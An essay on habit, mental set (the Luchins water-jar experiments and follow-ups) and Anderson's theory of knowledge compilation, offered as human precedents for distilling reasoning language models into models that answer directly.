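# Einstellung, proceduralization and tacit expertise as human precedents for distilled reasoning in AI

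## What does it mean for a procedure to outlive its reasons?

People who practise a method long enough stop working it out each time, and some keep using it after the circumstances that made it sensible have changed. For example, someone new to a town compares two or three roads to work, chooses the one that avoids the level crossing, and after a few months drives it while thinking about something else. Then a shorter road opens. She has seen the signs for it and has even used it on a Sunday, but on Monday she takes the old road again. Psychologists have studied this kind of persistence for about a century, in puzzle solvers, chess players, commuters and rats. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI models to answer directly where they once needed long written reasoning.

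Three terms describe what happens to the driver. Deliberation is working out what to do at the time of acting, step by step, through search or explicit reasoning; she did this when she compared the roads. A compiled procedure is a fast response, learned from earlier deliberation, that runs without repeating it. (The word "compiled" comes from computing, where a compiler translates a program once so that the machine doesn't have to interpret it on every run.) The rationale is the set of facts and goals that made the procedure right when she adopted it: where the crossing is, how long the queue there lasts, and her wish to arrive by nine.

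Compiled procedures are a broader category than habits. Wood and Rünger (2016), in *Psychology of Habit*, give two defining features of a habit: recurring environmental cues trigger it, and short-term changes in the person's goals do not alter it. Someone who has memorized that seven eights are fifty-six no longer adds up eights, but still produces the number only when a calculation calls for it. A fast response learned from deliberation may therefore still be sensitive to goals, and finding out requires a separate test.

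Following a procedure without thinking of its reasons is also different from following one whose reasons no longer hold. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) uses the example of fastening a seat belt. The habit serves the goal of safety, which remains a good reason to wear the belt even on trips when the wearer does not think of it.

Most of the benefit comes from that absence. Deliberate thought draws on limited working memory, and Wood and Rünger treat habit as the efficient default, which people depart from when they have both the motive and the capacity to think. In one study they review, people recorded their actions once an hour, and about 43% were things they did almost daily and usually in the same context. Reasoning through all of these would leave little time for anything else. Central Queensland University's *Habit drives most daily actions, research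 reveals*, a summary of a 2025 study by Amanda Rebar and colleagues, describes intentional action as slow and effortful and habit as smooth. Grace Vincent, a co-author, adds in AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* that habit prompts about two-thirds of what people do each day, and that most of the time those habits agree with their intentions. The agreement may be somewhat overstated, because people tend to infer from how often they do something that they must have intended it.

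A compiled procedure can be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. As a rough model, suppose that deliberating takes effort *c* each time and always gives the right result, while the procedure gives a wrong result on a fraction *q* of occasions, each doing harm *L*, measured in the same units as *c*. Compiling is then worthwhile as long as *qL* < *c*. But *q* can rise without any signal, for example when a road opens or a price changes, and the obvious way to find out is to deliberate, which takes the effort that the procedure saves. Abraham Luchins, a psychologist who studied rigid problem solving in the 1940s, similarly accepted that habit is useful and reserved his warning for the case in which "the habit masters the individual" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect*, 2022).

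### Four meanings of "outliving"

To say that a procedure has outlived its reasons can mean several different things. The driver could be in any of these positions:

- A better procedure exists. The old road still gets her to work on time, and the new one would save her ten minutes.
- The procedure now fails. The council has closed the old road at the bridge, and she drives up to the barrier.
- She cannot say why the procedure works. She has forgotten about the level crossing, and when a passenger asks why she goes this way she answers that it is the way to work.
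- She values the procedure for its own sake. She has grown fond of the old road and would take it even if someone proved to her that the new one was faster.

Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used a strike on the London Underground to measure how often commuters overlook a better route. The strike, on 5 and 6 February 2014, closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of its duration. From travel-card records, the economists identified 6,946 regular morning commuters who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after normal service returned, those whom the strike had forced off their usual route were more likely than the rest to be travelling by a different one. The gap was 5.4 percentage points under the economists' preferred definition of "forced off", and between 1.2 and 2.8 points under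 the others. Because every old route was open again, they infer that the commuters who switched had found a better route that had been available all along.

The strike shows that commuters had not been using better routes, but not that their original reasons had stopped applying. Many had probably never known about the alternative, since the effect was stronger in areas where the schematic Tube map distorts distances more. It is also not obvious that they had chosen badly. Larcom, Rauch and Willems cite an older distinction between the best choice without search costs and the best choice once those costs are counted. In the 2015 version, they argue that search costs are unlikely to explain their findings. In the abstract of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version, they say a little more carefully that search costs "alone" are unlikely to.

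Wood and Rünger describe experiments on travel choices that ignorance explains less well, because the alternatives were on offer. People with stronger habits of cycling or driving looked up less information, considered fewer options and biased their search towards their usual choice. When the experimenters made participants attend more closely to the decision, the participants chose other options for a while, then went back to their usual one. Habit and ignorance evidently reinforce each other, since a person who searches less also learns less about the alternatives. The standard laboratory case is Luchins's water-jar task, in which people who have practised a long method keep using it where a short one would do. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil describe this effect as holding across a wide variety of samples and tasks.

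A procedure that fails outright, by contrast, usually leaves a trace of the failure. Wood and colleagues begin with an example from Kruglanski and Szumowska, in which a professor, perhaps thinking about his research, walks to the door he has used for years although he knows it is closed for renovation. He realises his mistake only when he reaches the door, and then turns towards another entrance. Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Wood and colleagues argue that the familiar walk across campus triggered the familiar path directly. Kruglanski and Szumowska hold that all action serves some goal, so a leftover goal of using the old door must have outweighed the goal of using the new one. Wood and colleagues object that nobody could ever refute this, since a defender can propose another goal whenever an experiment rules one out. This is a good objection to the rival view, but it does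 not establish their own, which requires experiments that vary what people want and test whether their behaviour changes accordingly.

People can keep using a procedure after it stops working when the change is not obvious. Wood and colleagues describe an experiment by Hassin and colleagues in which the correct choices in a repeated task changed several times without warning. Participants kept giving answers that no longer worked, unless the experimenters had first primed them with the idea of achievement. Priming effects have a poor replication record, so the priming result deserves some caution, but the persistence is the relevant finding here.

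A procedure may be the best one available even if the person using it can't say why it works. Plenty of good cooks rest their dough without knowing what resting does to it. This gap in knowledge is easily confused with another, between what prompted an action and what the person says prompted it. Carden and Wood (2018) observe that people commonly explain their habits by their goals even when those goals no longer guide what they do. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports two studies of this second gap: an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and a record of everyday coffee drinking by 112 American students. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as moods and other inner states did, but the participants' explanations emphasised the inner states. A driver may therefore give a fluent reason for taking the old road that is unrelated to why she took it this morning.

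*The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) is the classic statement of the idea that a means can turn into an end. Gordon Allport, a personality psychologist, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living still craves it after becoming a wealthy banker. In another, a good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money.

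Some of Allport's evidence is weaker than these cases. He cites an experiment in which rats that had learned a long path kept using it for a time after they had also learned a short one. The rats persisted with an inferior method, but that gives no reason to think they wanted the long path. The psychologist William McDougall also objected that if practised mechanisms turn into motives, then walking and dressing, which people practise more than almost anything, should be enormously strong motives, and they are not. Allport conceded this and concluded that a skill motivates a person while they are still perfecting it, but mostly serves other motives once it is automatic. If he is right, using a procedure automatically is no evidence that a person values it, and may even be slight evidence that they don't.

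Evidence that one of these conditions holds therefore doesn't show whether the other three do. The driver who loves the old road may know how much time she loses and remember why she first chose it. The commuter who overlooks a faster line may not be attached to the slower one.

### Language models, chains of thought and distillation

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a body of example text.

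A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It helps because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) treats the chain as a working memory that makes written intermediate results available to the next step. The model first draws *Z* from p(*Z* | *x*) and then *A* from p(*A* | *x*, *Z*), where *x* is the question, *Z* is the chain and *A* is the answer. This fits the definition of deliberation because the steps happen at the time of acting and the answer can depend on them.

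It is less certain whether the chain also describes the model's real reasons. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning tokens, which support the final answer, from the reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading the same tokens as English. When training optimises only the final answer, the English need not be a true account of the computation.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is a model that searches or reasons before it answers, and the student can start out as a copy of it. What the student learns depends on how much of the teacher's output the developers keep. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares the options under names borrowed from the psychology of fast and slow thinking. In "System-2 distillation" the student trains on the full reasoning and the answer, and learns to write out its own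 reasoning. In "System-1 distillation" it trains on the final answer only, and acquires a compiled procedure. Developers can also mix the two, including the full reasoning in 20, 40 or 60% of the examples. *Program Distillation* (2026) describes an extreme form, in which the language model's ability is turned into ordinary executable programs that run without a model.

Answer-only training leaves out the reasoning behind each answer. Suppose a haulage firm has a reasoning model, the teacher, that reads the day's notices and picks a route. Today the lorry weighs 9 tonnes, the bridge has a limit of 7.5 tonnes, and the ring road is open. The teacher writes that the lorry is too heavy for the bridge and that the ring road is the only other way out, then answers "ring road". The developers delete the reasoning and train a student model on the notices and the answer. They do this for ten thousand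 lorries, all of them heavy, and the student learns to answer "ring road" every time, in two or three tokens where the teacher used a hundred.

The student may compare weight with limit somewhere in its internal calculations, or it may produce "ring road" whenever the depot's name appears. Both rules fit every training example. Formally, the developers fit the student to p(*A* | *x*) = Σ p(*Z* | *x*) p(*A* | *x*, *Z*), where the sum runs over every chain the teacher might have written. The sum preserves how often each answer comes out but discards the steps that led to it. The fit also covers only the kinds of *x* in the training set, which contained no light vehicles. The two rules could therefore give different answers for a four-tonne van, for which the bridge is twice as quick.

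A model trained in this way may inherit the weaknesses of practised people, and the haulage model can be tested for each of them separately. It may send the van round by the ring road. It may still answer "ring road" when the notices report that the road is closed. When asked why, it may cite the weight limit, whether or not the limit affected its answer. If it had some influence over the firm's planning, it might push for the ring road even where the firm gains nothing by it, which would be the nearest thing to valuing the route for its own sake. Human evidence is only a limited guide to which of these to expect, because the driver compiled her own reasoning over months of practice, while the student received only the conclusions of the teacher's reasoning.

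## What did the water-jar experiments show?

Abraham Luchins's water-jar task separates two of the driver's situations. In some problems the old method still works but a better one exists, as when the shorter road opened. In one problem the old method fails, as when the council closed the bridge. According to Shulman's 1951 master's thesis at McGill University, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, the psychologists Zener and Duncker had tried the idea in Berlin in unpublished experiments between 1925 and 1930. Luchins extended it to thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling, and published the results in 1942. He used the German word Einstellung, which psychologists usually translate as "mental set", for persisting with a practised method when a better one is available or when the practised one fails.

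In each problem, the solver has three jars, A, B and C, with no measuring marks, and as much water as they need. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solver fills B and pours from it into A until A is full, which leaves 106 in B. Filling C from B twice removes 6 more, leaving 100. The method is B − A − 2C. This is a set problem, which only the long method solves. A critical problem has two solutions, the long one and a much shorter one, usually A − C or A + C. An extinction problem has only the short solution.

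| Problem | Jars A, B, C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Result of A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Critical | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Psychologists still use these numbers. For instance, the first two problems appear in *Mind the Trap*, a study of whether mindfulness practice reduces rigid thinking. In the standard series, as Shulman describes it, people solved six set problems, then two critical problems, one extinction problem and two more critical problems. A control group skipped the set problems.

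The best-known figures come from *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008). Over 80% of the people who had practised the long method kept using it on the critical problems. On the extinction problem, 64% of the practised group failed, compared with 5% of the controls. Shulman reports similar results for college freshmen, who used the long method in 77% of their solutions to the first two critical problems. They then faced the extinction problem, which requires the short method, but still used the long method in over 60% of their solutions to the last two critical problems.

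Almost everyone in the control group, which had not practised, could solve the extinction problem, so its difficulty does not explain why the practised group failed. The practised group had more experience with water jars than the controls and did far worse. Luchins concluded that repetition had produced a blind attitude, in which people applied a method without looking at the problem in front of them. He attributed this to the situation rather than to a general human tendency.

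### Luchins's attempts to prevent it

If the situation causes the effect, changing the situation should remove it. Luchins tried many changes, the simplest of which was a warning. When he told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, according to Futility Closet. The warning did not tell them what to look for, so these people must already have known the arithmetic they needed but lacked a reason to look. The others may have ignored the warning, or they may have looked and found nothing.

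Other changes did less, and some made the effect worse. When Luchins put people under time pressure, they stuck to the long method more firmly, even though the short one would have saved them time. In 1950 he and Edith Luchins replaced the numbers on paper with actual jars and fluid, hoping that a concrete task would weaken the set. This had little success, and they suspected that people had carried over their attitudes toward school arithmetic. They opened their paper, in a passage reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, by describing earlier preventive measures as "quite ineffective" on the whole.

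Psychologists in the same period tried to strengthen the effect by putting people under stress. In one of several such studies that Shulman reviews, Harris insulted participants, gave them an unsolvable problem or told them that they had neurotic tendencies. The stressed participants were no more likely than the others to use the long method on the critical problem, but they had more trouble solving the extinction problem. This suggests that overlooking a better method and being unable to abandon a failed one are partly separate weaknesses, although both tend to be called "rigidity".

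### Does more practice make the effect stronger?

Luchins claimed that the amount of practice makes no difference once a person has solved one set problem. Crooks and McNeil object that he never gave systematic evidence for this, and in 2009 they tested it. They recruited 107 American undergraduates but excluded ten because of procedural errors and 16 who had already heard of the task. Each of the remaining 81 solved 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems, followed by two critical problems, an extinction problem and two more critical problems. Crooks and McNeil asked them to work as fast as they could without losing accuracy.

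| Set problems solved first | Short method on both early critical problems | Failed the extinction problem | Short method on both later critical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 11% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 0% | 73% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 25% | 38% |
| 40 | 7% | 57% | 29% |

Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong, because flexibility fell as practice increased. They gave each student one point for every critical problem solved by the short method and one for solving the extinction problem. Scores fell roughly linearly as the number of set problems increased, and this linear trend accounted for 71% of the variance between the groups. Students also became faster with practice. Those who solved five set problems took 41 seconds on the last one, while those who solved forty took 18 seconds.

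Their statistics are somewhat less direct evidence against Luchins than they suggest. The trend lines for flexibility include students who had no practice, and Luchins never denied that some practice differs from none. On the early critical problems, use of the short method drops from 76% to 22% after the first set problem, then falls only to 7% after forty, which is fairly close to what he claimed.

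The other two columns are harder for him to explain. Nearly everyone who had solved ten set problems or fewer could still solve the extinction problem, but more than half of those who had solved forty could not. Use of the short method on the later critical problems fell with each increase in the number of set problems. Every student in the group with ten set problems solved the extinction problem, and so had just used the short method, but 40% of them went back to the long method at least once in the next two problems. A single set problem is thus enough to stop most people noticing a better method, and further practice makes it harder for them to recover once the old one has failed.

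The groups were small. The percentages and totals fit group sizes of 21, 9, 11, 10, 16 and 14, so the absence of failures after ten set problems rests on ten people. The last column should also be read with some caution, because the paper's text gives 44 as the number of students who used the short method on both later problems, while the percentages in its table imply about 52. The students with forty problems also worked for longer, so they may have been tired or bored. Crooks and McNeil think this unlikely to explain much, because total time never differed by more than half an hour and students solved their fortieth set problem faster than their first.

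The failure rates in the two studies also differ. After five set problems, none of Crooks and McNeil's students failed the extinction problem, whereas 64% of Luchins's participants failed it after about as many. Only the students given forty set problems failed at a similar rate, 57%. The populations differed, and the time pressure may have too, but neither study isolates the cause. The 64% is therefore better treated as a result from Luchins's conditions than as a general failure rate.

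Crooks and McNeil found that the effect did not reverse within forty problems, although one theory had predicted that it eventually would. According to the hierarchical competing systems account of Marcovitch, Zelazo and their colleagues, practice first strengthens the old response and then, once the response is automatic, frees attention that the person can use to reflect and override it. Babies seem to follow this pattern when they search for a hidden object. They keep reaching for the place where they found it before, and the error first grows and then shrinks with the number of earlier successes. Crooks and McNeil allow that the water-jar method may need more than forty problems to become automatic, or that people may use the spare attention only when prompted.

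### Is persistence a sensible use of time?

Theories of skill such as John Anderson's ACT explain the effect by the strengthening of rules that have worked before, which leaves open whether persistence is a mistake. Shulman doubted in 1951 that it was. He pointed out that a practised person solves a critical problem by the long method in a few seconds, and would probably need longer to stop and look for the short one. Crooks and McNeil's times suggest that he exaggerated, since students took 18 seconds even after forty set problems. But a search also takes time, and in a series where the long method has never failed, the person has no reason to expect a search to be worthwhile.

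In *Reconstructing the Einstellung effect*, Binz and Schulz (2021) built a model based on this doubt. They reconstructed the data from Luchins's original conditions, including the warnings, the time pressure and the series that alternated between types of problem. According to the abstract of the 2022 journal version, the model can explain all of the effects they observed. It assumes that people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid demanding mental computation and learn what kind of problem to expect. When Binz and Schulz removed any one of these assumptions, the model no longer reproduced all of the results.

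Models of this family commonly use the rule π(*m*) ∝ p(*m*) e^(β*u*(*m*)), where π(*m*) is the probability that a person uses method *m*, p(*m*) is their prior preference for it from experience, and *u*(*m*) is how useful it is for the present problem. The number β represents how much thinking the person can do. If β is zero, they follow their prior preference, and as β grows, they become more likely to choose the most useful method.

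A toy calculation shows how the rule works. Suppose that after *n* set problems a person favours the long method by *n* + 1 to 1. The odds of using the short method are then *K*/(*n* + 1), where *K* is e raised to the power β times the short method's advantage. Let *K* be 2 on a critical problem, where the advantage is slight, and 60 on an extinction problem, where the long method fails. After five set problems, the probability of using the short method is 25% on a critical problem and 91% on an extinction problem. After forty, it is 5% and 59%. These values of *K* are invented, with Crooks and McNeil's table in mind, and are not Binz and Schulz's estimates. They show that one rule can produce both an early failure to notice the short method and a later failure to abandon the long one. The rule also fits the effect of time pressure, if time pressure lowers β. Halving β reduces *K* on the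 extinction problem from 60 to about 8, and success after five set problems drops from 91% to 56%.

This reading is persuasive for the critical problems. Both methods give the right answer, and unless the instructions ask for the shorter one, only the experimenter's standard makes it better. The long method solves ten of the eleven problems in Luchins's series, so someone who never looks for an alternative gets one wrong, which may be worth it to avoid searching on the other ten.

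The extinction failures are harder to defend on these grounds. A person who applies the long method to jars of 28, 76 and 3 gets 42 units instead of 25, and anyone who finishes the sum can see the error. The method's earlier successes are then no longer a reason to use it on this problem. Looking for another method takes little effort, since 95% of the controls find the answer. If practised people were merely saving effort, most of them should also find it once they knew that the old method had failed.

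Some evidence suggests that they do look for an alternative, but in the wrong place. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit disorder, reviews studies in which people thought aloud or had their eye movements recorded during the water-jar task. People searching for an alternative kept starting with the wrong element of the problem, and those who never found the short method kept attending to the parts of the standard solution. Binz and Schulz could reply that a search guided by prior preferences will try likely candidates first, which is sensible on average. That is a fair reply, but persistence seems to save effort only while the old method works. When it fails, people who persist are still at a disadvantage to the controls, even if a model predicts that disadvantage.

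### Real jars, and baboons

Much of this evidence comes from numbers on paper or a screen, where a long method takes little more effort than a short one. *Einstellung defused* (2011) reports two experiments from Kingston University in which some participants solved the problems with actual jars at a sink and others solved them on paper. Those at the sink persisted significantly less with the long method. Visuospatial skill predicted how often participants persisted at the sink but not on paper.

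The Kingston result seems to contradict the Luchinses' disappointing trial with real fluid sixty years earlier, and the reason is not obvious. Pouring makes a long method more tiring, so the result agrees with Binz and Schulz's assumption that people avoid physical effort. Being able to see how much water each jar holds and try things out without planning the whole sequence may also help. Whatever the reason, a set that appears strong in paper problems can weaken when people work with real jars and water.

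A comparison with baboons raises a different difficulty. *Baboons (Papio papio), but not humans, break cognitive set* (Pope, Meguerditchian and colleagues, 2015) replaced the arithmetic with a touch-screen task. Pope's 2018 dissertation, *Differences in Cognitive Flexibility Within the Primate Lineage and Across Human Cultures*, gives the details. Players first learned to watch two red squares flash one after the other in two of four positions, then touch those positions in the same order. A blue triangle then appeared, and touching it earned a reward. In the test, the triangle was there from the start in half the human trials and a fifth of the baboon trials, so the player could skip the squares and touch it at once.

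All 15 baboons took the shortcut the first time it appeared, and they used the full sequence in only 3 of the 1,790 trials where the shortcut was available. Of the 104 human visitors to Zoo Atlanta, only seven used the shortcut in more than half of their trials. Fifty used it at least once, so many of them found that it worked and then went back to the sequence. Children aged seven to ten took it more readily than adolescents or adults. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019) found a similar contrast between 60 people and a group of 22 capuchins and 7 rhesus macaques. In *Optional-switch cognitive flexibility in primates*, Pope, Fagot and colleagues found that chimpanzees fell between baboons and humans.

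The baboons averaged 12,945 training trials and the humans 35, so the baboons should have been the more rigid group if repetition alone produced the set. Animals can develop a set too, however. Shulman trained ten rats on a short path to food and then used a harness to force them along a zigzag path about fifty times. After he removed the harness, they still chose the zigzag path far more often than they had before the forced runs.

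Pope considers several reasons for the human result. People may treat the sequence as a single rule, while baboons respond to each step separately and link the triangle directly to the reward. The sequence also requires the player to remember two positions, which is harder for baboons and young children than for adults, so baboons and young children gain more from skipping it. One seven-year-old in a pilot test was pleased when the triangle was already there, because he didn't have to remember the squares. The task had no extinction problem, so it does not show whether baboons would also recover better than people when the old method fails.

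Some people may have thought that the shortcut was against the rules. One participant in the pilot test thought the early triangle was "a trap". In a later experiment, Pope tracked people's eyes and found that they saw the triangle but did not use it. Watching a video of someone taking the shortcut made people more likely to take it. Those who think the shortcut is forbidden persist with the longer method at least partly because they misunderstand what the experimenter wants, which an observer could easily mistake for habit.

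## How does practice turn reasoning into a procedure, and what is lost?

The water-jar experiments show that practised people keep using a method they no longer need, but they do not show what practice changed in those people. John Anderson proposed an answer, a theory called ACT, in enough detail to run as a computer program. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) separates declarative knowledge from procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge consists of facts and instructions that a person can recall, state and use for many purposes. Procedural knowledge consists of IF-THEN rules, called production rules, that apply as soon as their conditions are met. According to ACT, people first learn a skill as a set of facts, and practice then turns the facts into rules. Anderson called this change knowledge compilation.

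Beginners have no rules specific to a new task, so they rely on general ones, such as "try the methods on the list one at a time", and fill in the details with facts they have just learned. Anderson watched three high-school students learn geometry proofs this way. Their textbook listed the kinds of reason a proof may use without explaining how to find the right one, but the students still had some success with the first problem.

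Reasoning from memorized facts is slow, because each fact has to be retrieved from long-term memory and held in mind while the person uses it. One student needed many long pauses to work out that a rule about congruent triangles applied to his problem, and he kept forgetting his intermediate results. A few problems later he recognized that the same rule applied, in his words, "right off the top of my head". He no longer recited the rule, and he matched it to the diagram in one step rather than piece by piece.

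### From looking up a number to dialling it

Anderson explains this change by two processes, composition and proceduralization, and illustrates them with a telephone number. Suppose a caller knows as a fact that Mary's number is 432-2815. The caller also has two general rules for dialling any number. The first is to dial the first digit, and the second is to dial the digit after the one just dialled.

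1. Composition merges rules that fire one after the other. The caller now has a single rule that dials the first two digits of any number. She still has to recall the number in order to use it.
2. Proceduralization writes the recalled facts into the rule. "The first digit" becomes 4 and "the next digit" becomes 3, so she no longer needs to recall them.
3. Further rounds of both processes add the remaining digits, until the rule is "IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815."

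The final rule takes one step where the general rules took seven. It also leaves working memory free, so the caller can more easily do something else while she dials. But she can use it only to call Mary, whereas she could use the original rules to call anyone.

Neves and Anderson measured the saving in an experiment. Three people practised giving reasons for the lines of proofs in an invented logic, and had to ask a computer each time they wanted to see an earlier line or a postulate. The first proof took them about 25 minutes. After 90 proofs, or roughly ten hours of practice, many proofs took less than two minutes. The number of requests fell in proportion to *P*^−0.35, and the time per request in proportion to *P*^−0.20, where *P* is the number of proofs practised. After 90 proofs, these curves give about a fifth as many requests as the first proof, each taking about two-fifths as long.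 The drop in requests fits Anderson's theory, although people who had simply memorized the postulates would also have stopped asking for them.

### When Mary changes her number

Anderson's example ends with the finished rule, but suppose Mary then moves house and gets a new number. The caller learns it and can recite it when asked. The next time the caller wants to ring Mary, the old rule still fires, because its only condition is the goal of dialling Mary's number. Her general rules could dial the new number, but only after she recalls it. The old rule doesn't require that step, so she may have dialled 432-2815 before the new number comes to mind.

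The theory thus predicts a mistake even though the person has the right information. It also suggests that saying the new number aloud before picking up the phone would help, because the general rules would then have the digits they need and a better chance of acting first.

Recovery depends on how much a mistake weakens the old rule. In Anderson's program, a new rule starts with a strength of 0.1 and gains 0.025 each time it applies, so after 200 calls the old rule has a strength of 5.1. A failure reduces the strength by "a multiplicative factor of .25", which could mean that it falls to a quarter or by a quarter. The old rule becomes weaker than a new one after three wrong numbers on the first reading and after fourteen on the second. Anderson describes the exact values as somewhat arbitrary, but on either reading a failure weakens a strong rule far more than a success strengthens it.

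This correction works only if the caller learns she was wrong. The program counts a success whenever a rule applies and nothing indicates an error, so if the old number leads to an anonymous voicemail and she leaves a message, the rule becomes slightly stronger.

Compiling a fact into a rule makes the fact unnecessary but does not erase it. Anderson notes that people occasionally find they can dial a number but not recite it, and he suggests that they forgot the stated number because they stopped using it. On this view, the rule leads to the loss indirectly, because a person who can dial without recalling the number rarely needs to recall it. The rationale should be even easier to forget. A caller may once have had a reason for ringing Mary at home rather than at the office, but dialling never required the caller to think of it.

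### Which conditions survive

A person can still respond to their surroundings after compiling a procedure. Taatgen (2000), in *Proceduralization in ACT-R*, a technical note on a later version of Anderson's theory, gives the example of making tea from a recipe. One general rule recalls the next line of the recipe, which is to check that the water is boiling. Another carries out the check by looking at the pan. Compiling merges the two into a rule that no longer recalls the line but still applies only if the water is boiling. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, states the general principle that this kind of learning removes memory retrievals but not interactions with the environment.

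Anderson imagines a procedure in which one step is to pull a lever. A person still working from instructions takes each step separately and can consider whether pulling the lever would do harm in the present situation. Once they have compiled the procedure, pulling the lever is part of a prepackaged sequence, and many of these safety checks are gone.

Suppose the lever is on a machine with a guard, and the operator has a rule to stop if the guard is open when the next step is to pull the lever. Composition merges only rules that have fired. If the guard was closed throughout practice, the stopping rule never fired, so it is left out of the merged sequence. The operator still has the rule, but the sequence now runs without a pause in which the rule could apply. Another operator may have looked at the guard every time and pulled the lever only after seeing it closed. Her rule for pulling the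 lever includes the closed guard as a condition, and composition preserves that condition. A check therefore survives if it was used during practice, regardless of its importance.

| Part of the original reasoning | After compiling |
|---|---|
| The goal, such as dialling Mary's number | Remains as a condition |
| Something observed at the time, such as boiling water | Remains as a condition |
| A fact recalled from memory, such as Mary's digits | The rule contains the value it had during practice |
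| A safety check that never had to act | Missing from the rule |
| The reason for choosing the method | Missing, unless one of the steps depended on it |

When the driver who avoids the level crossing first compared the roads, she recalled the crossing from memory. Her compiled route contains the result of that comparison, so it would stay the same if the railway closed the line. But she will probably stop for a barrier across the road, because she can see it and watching the road was part of every trip.

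Anderson gives two reasons why people compile gradually, whereas a computer can compile a program all at once. One is that learners cannot tell which parts of an instruction will turn into actions until they have tried to follow it. The other is that gradual change protects against missing checks, because the person is still partly reasoning through the task when a check drops out and can notice and correct the mistake. He connects this with the folk wisdom that pilots make most of their errors at an intermediate stage of learning, when they have stopped monitoring some steps but have not yet refined the rules that replaced them.

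He also argues that compiled rules are fairly safe, because only sequences that have succeeded under checks from the person's other rules get compiled. This argument is reasonable for conditions like those of practice, but it doesn't cover situations that never came up, such as the open guard.

### How a practised method blocks a better one

Anderson applied the theory to Einstellung, using a geometry task from Luchins. Students practised proving that two angles are equal by first proving that two triangles are congruent. They then received a problem in which the two angles were opposite each other where two lines crossed. Such angles are always equal, so the proof takes one step. Students who had practised the triangle method tended to use it anyway, while students without the practice were much more likely to find the short proof.

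When several rules match a situation in ACT, specificity and strength determine which one applies. A rule with narrower conditions normally takes precedence over a broader one, so English speakers say "men" even though they also have a rule for adding *s*. If neither rule is narrower, the stronger one tends to apply. Before practice, the rule for crossing lines is chosen over the triangle method because it covers only angles at a crossing, while the triangle method starts with a rule that covers any two angles.

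Practice merges the steps of the triangle method into one rule, with conditions about triangles and their sides. The triangle rule and the crossing rule now each fit some situations that the other doesn't, so neither is narrower. When both fit, the stronger one is used, which favors the triangle rule after its recent run of successes.

Anderson argues that water-jar solvers learn a whole sequence of subtractions, because they become fixed on that particular sequence and overlook other, simpler subtractions. This counts against the simpler explanation that practice only strengthens the first step of the old method. He considers the effect a by-product of a generally useful adjustment, since methods that have worked recently will probably work again.

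Anderson also contrasts Einstellung, which is strong after about half a dozen problems, with automatic performance, which takes hundreds of trials. His evidence for the second figure includes Shiffrin and Schneider's (1977) *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, which distinguishes automatic detection from controlled search. In the task Anderson describes, people watched a rapid series of displays for items from a memorized set. When the targets and distractors stayed the same throughout, the size of the set and the number of items on display gradually had less effect on performance.

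Anderson infers that composition is fast and proceduralization slow. A composed rule is still general, while a proceduralized one is tied to particular contents, and it makes sense to specialize only after good evidence that the task will recur. The comparison is rather loose, because one experiment measures which method people choose and the other how quickly they respond. Even half a dozen problems may be more than are needed, since one practice problem was enough to make most students miss the short method in Crooks and McNeil's water-jar study. But a rule is weakest when it is new, so those students may have copied the solution they had just used.

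People can acquire a mental set long before their performance becomes automatic, so someone who persists with an old method may still be recalling the facts and reasoning from them.

### Production compilation and Soar

Anderson later gave up this version of knowledge compilation. According to Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, it had too little evidence to support it, and some of the rules it created made the program loop endlessly or stop too early. Taatgen and Anderson published its replacement, production compilation, in 2002. Production compilation is part of ACT-R, the successor to ACT, and combines composition and proceduralization in a single step. When two rules fire in sequence and a recalled fact connects them, the program merges the rules and writes the fact into the new rule.

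Each rule may retrieve at most one fact, which stops the merged rules from becoming too powerful. For example, a person who often adds 1, 2 and 3 can learn a rule that gives 6 immediately. Nobody seems to learn a rule that adds any three numbers in one step, although the older theories allowed it.

Taatgen and Lee used production compilation to model people learning a simulated air traffic control task. The instructions tell the learner to look at an area called Hold Level 1 when landing a plane, and that this area is at the bottom left of the screen. With practice, the model acquires a rule that moves its gaze to the bottom left whenever it has to land a plane. If a designer moved the area to the top right, the rule would still move the model's gaze to the bottom left.

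The model can also compile a single experience into a rule. After one successful landing of a DC-10 on the short runway, it may start sending every DC-10 there, although the task allows this only in some weather and runway conditions. Taatgen and Lee attribute the error to the strategy of repeating what worked before, not to compilation. The error does start there, but compilation turns one questionable use of a memory into a rule that applies in any weather, and the model then no longer retrieves the memory of the original landing.

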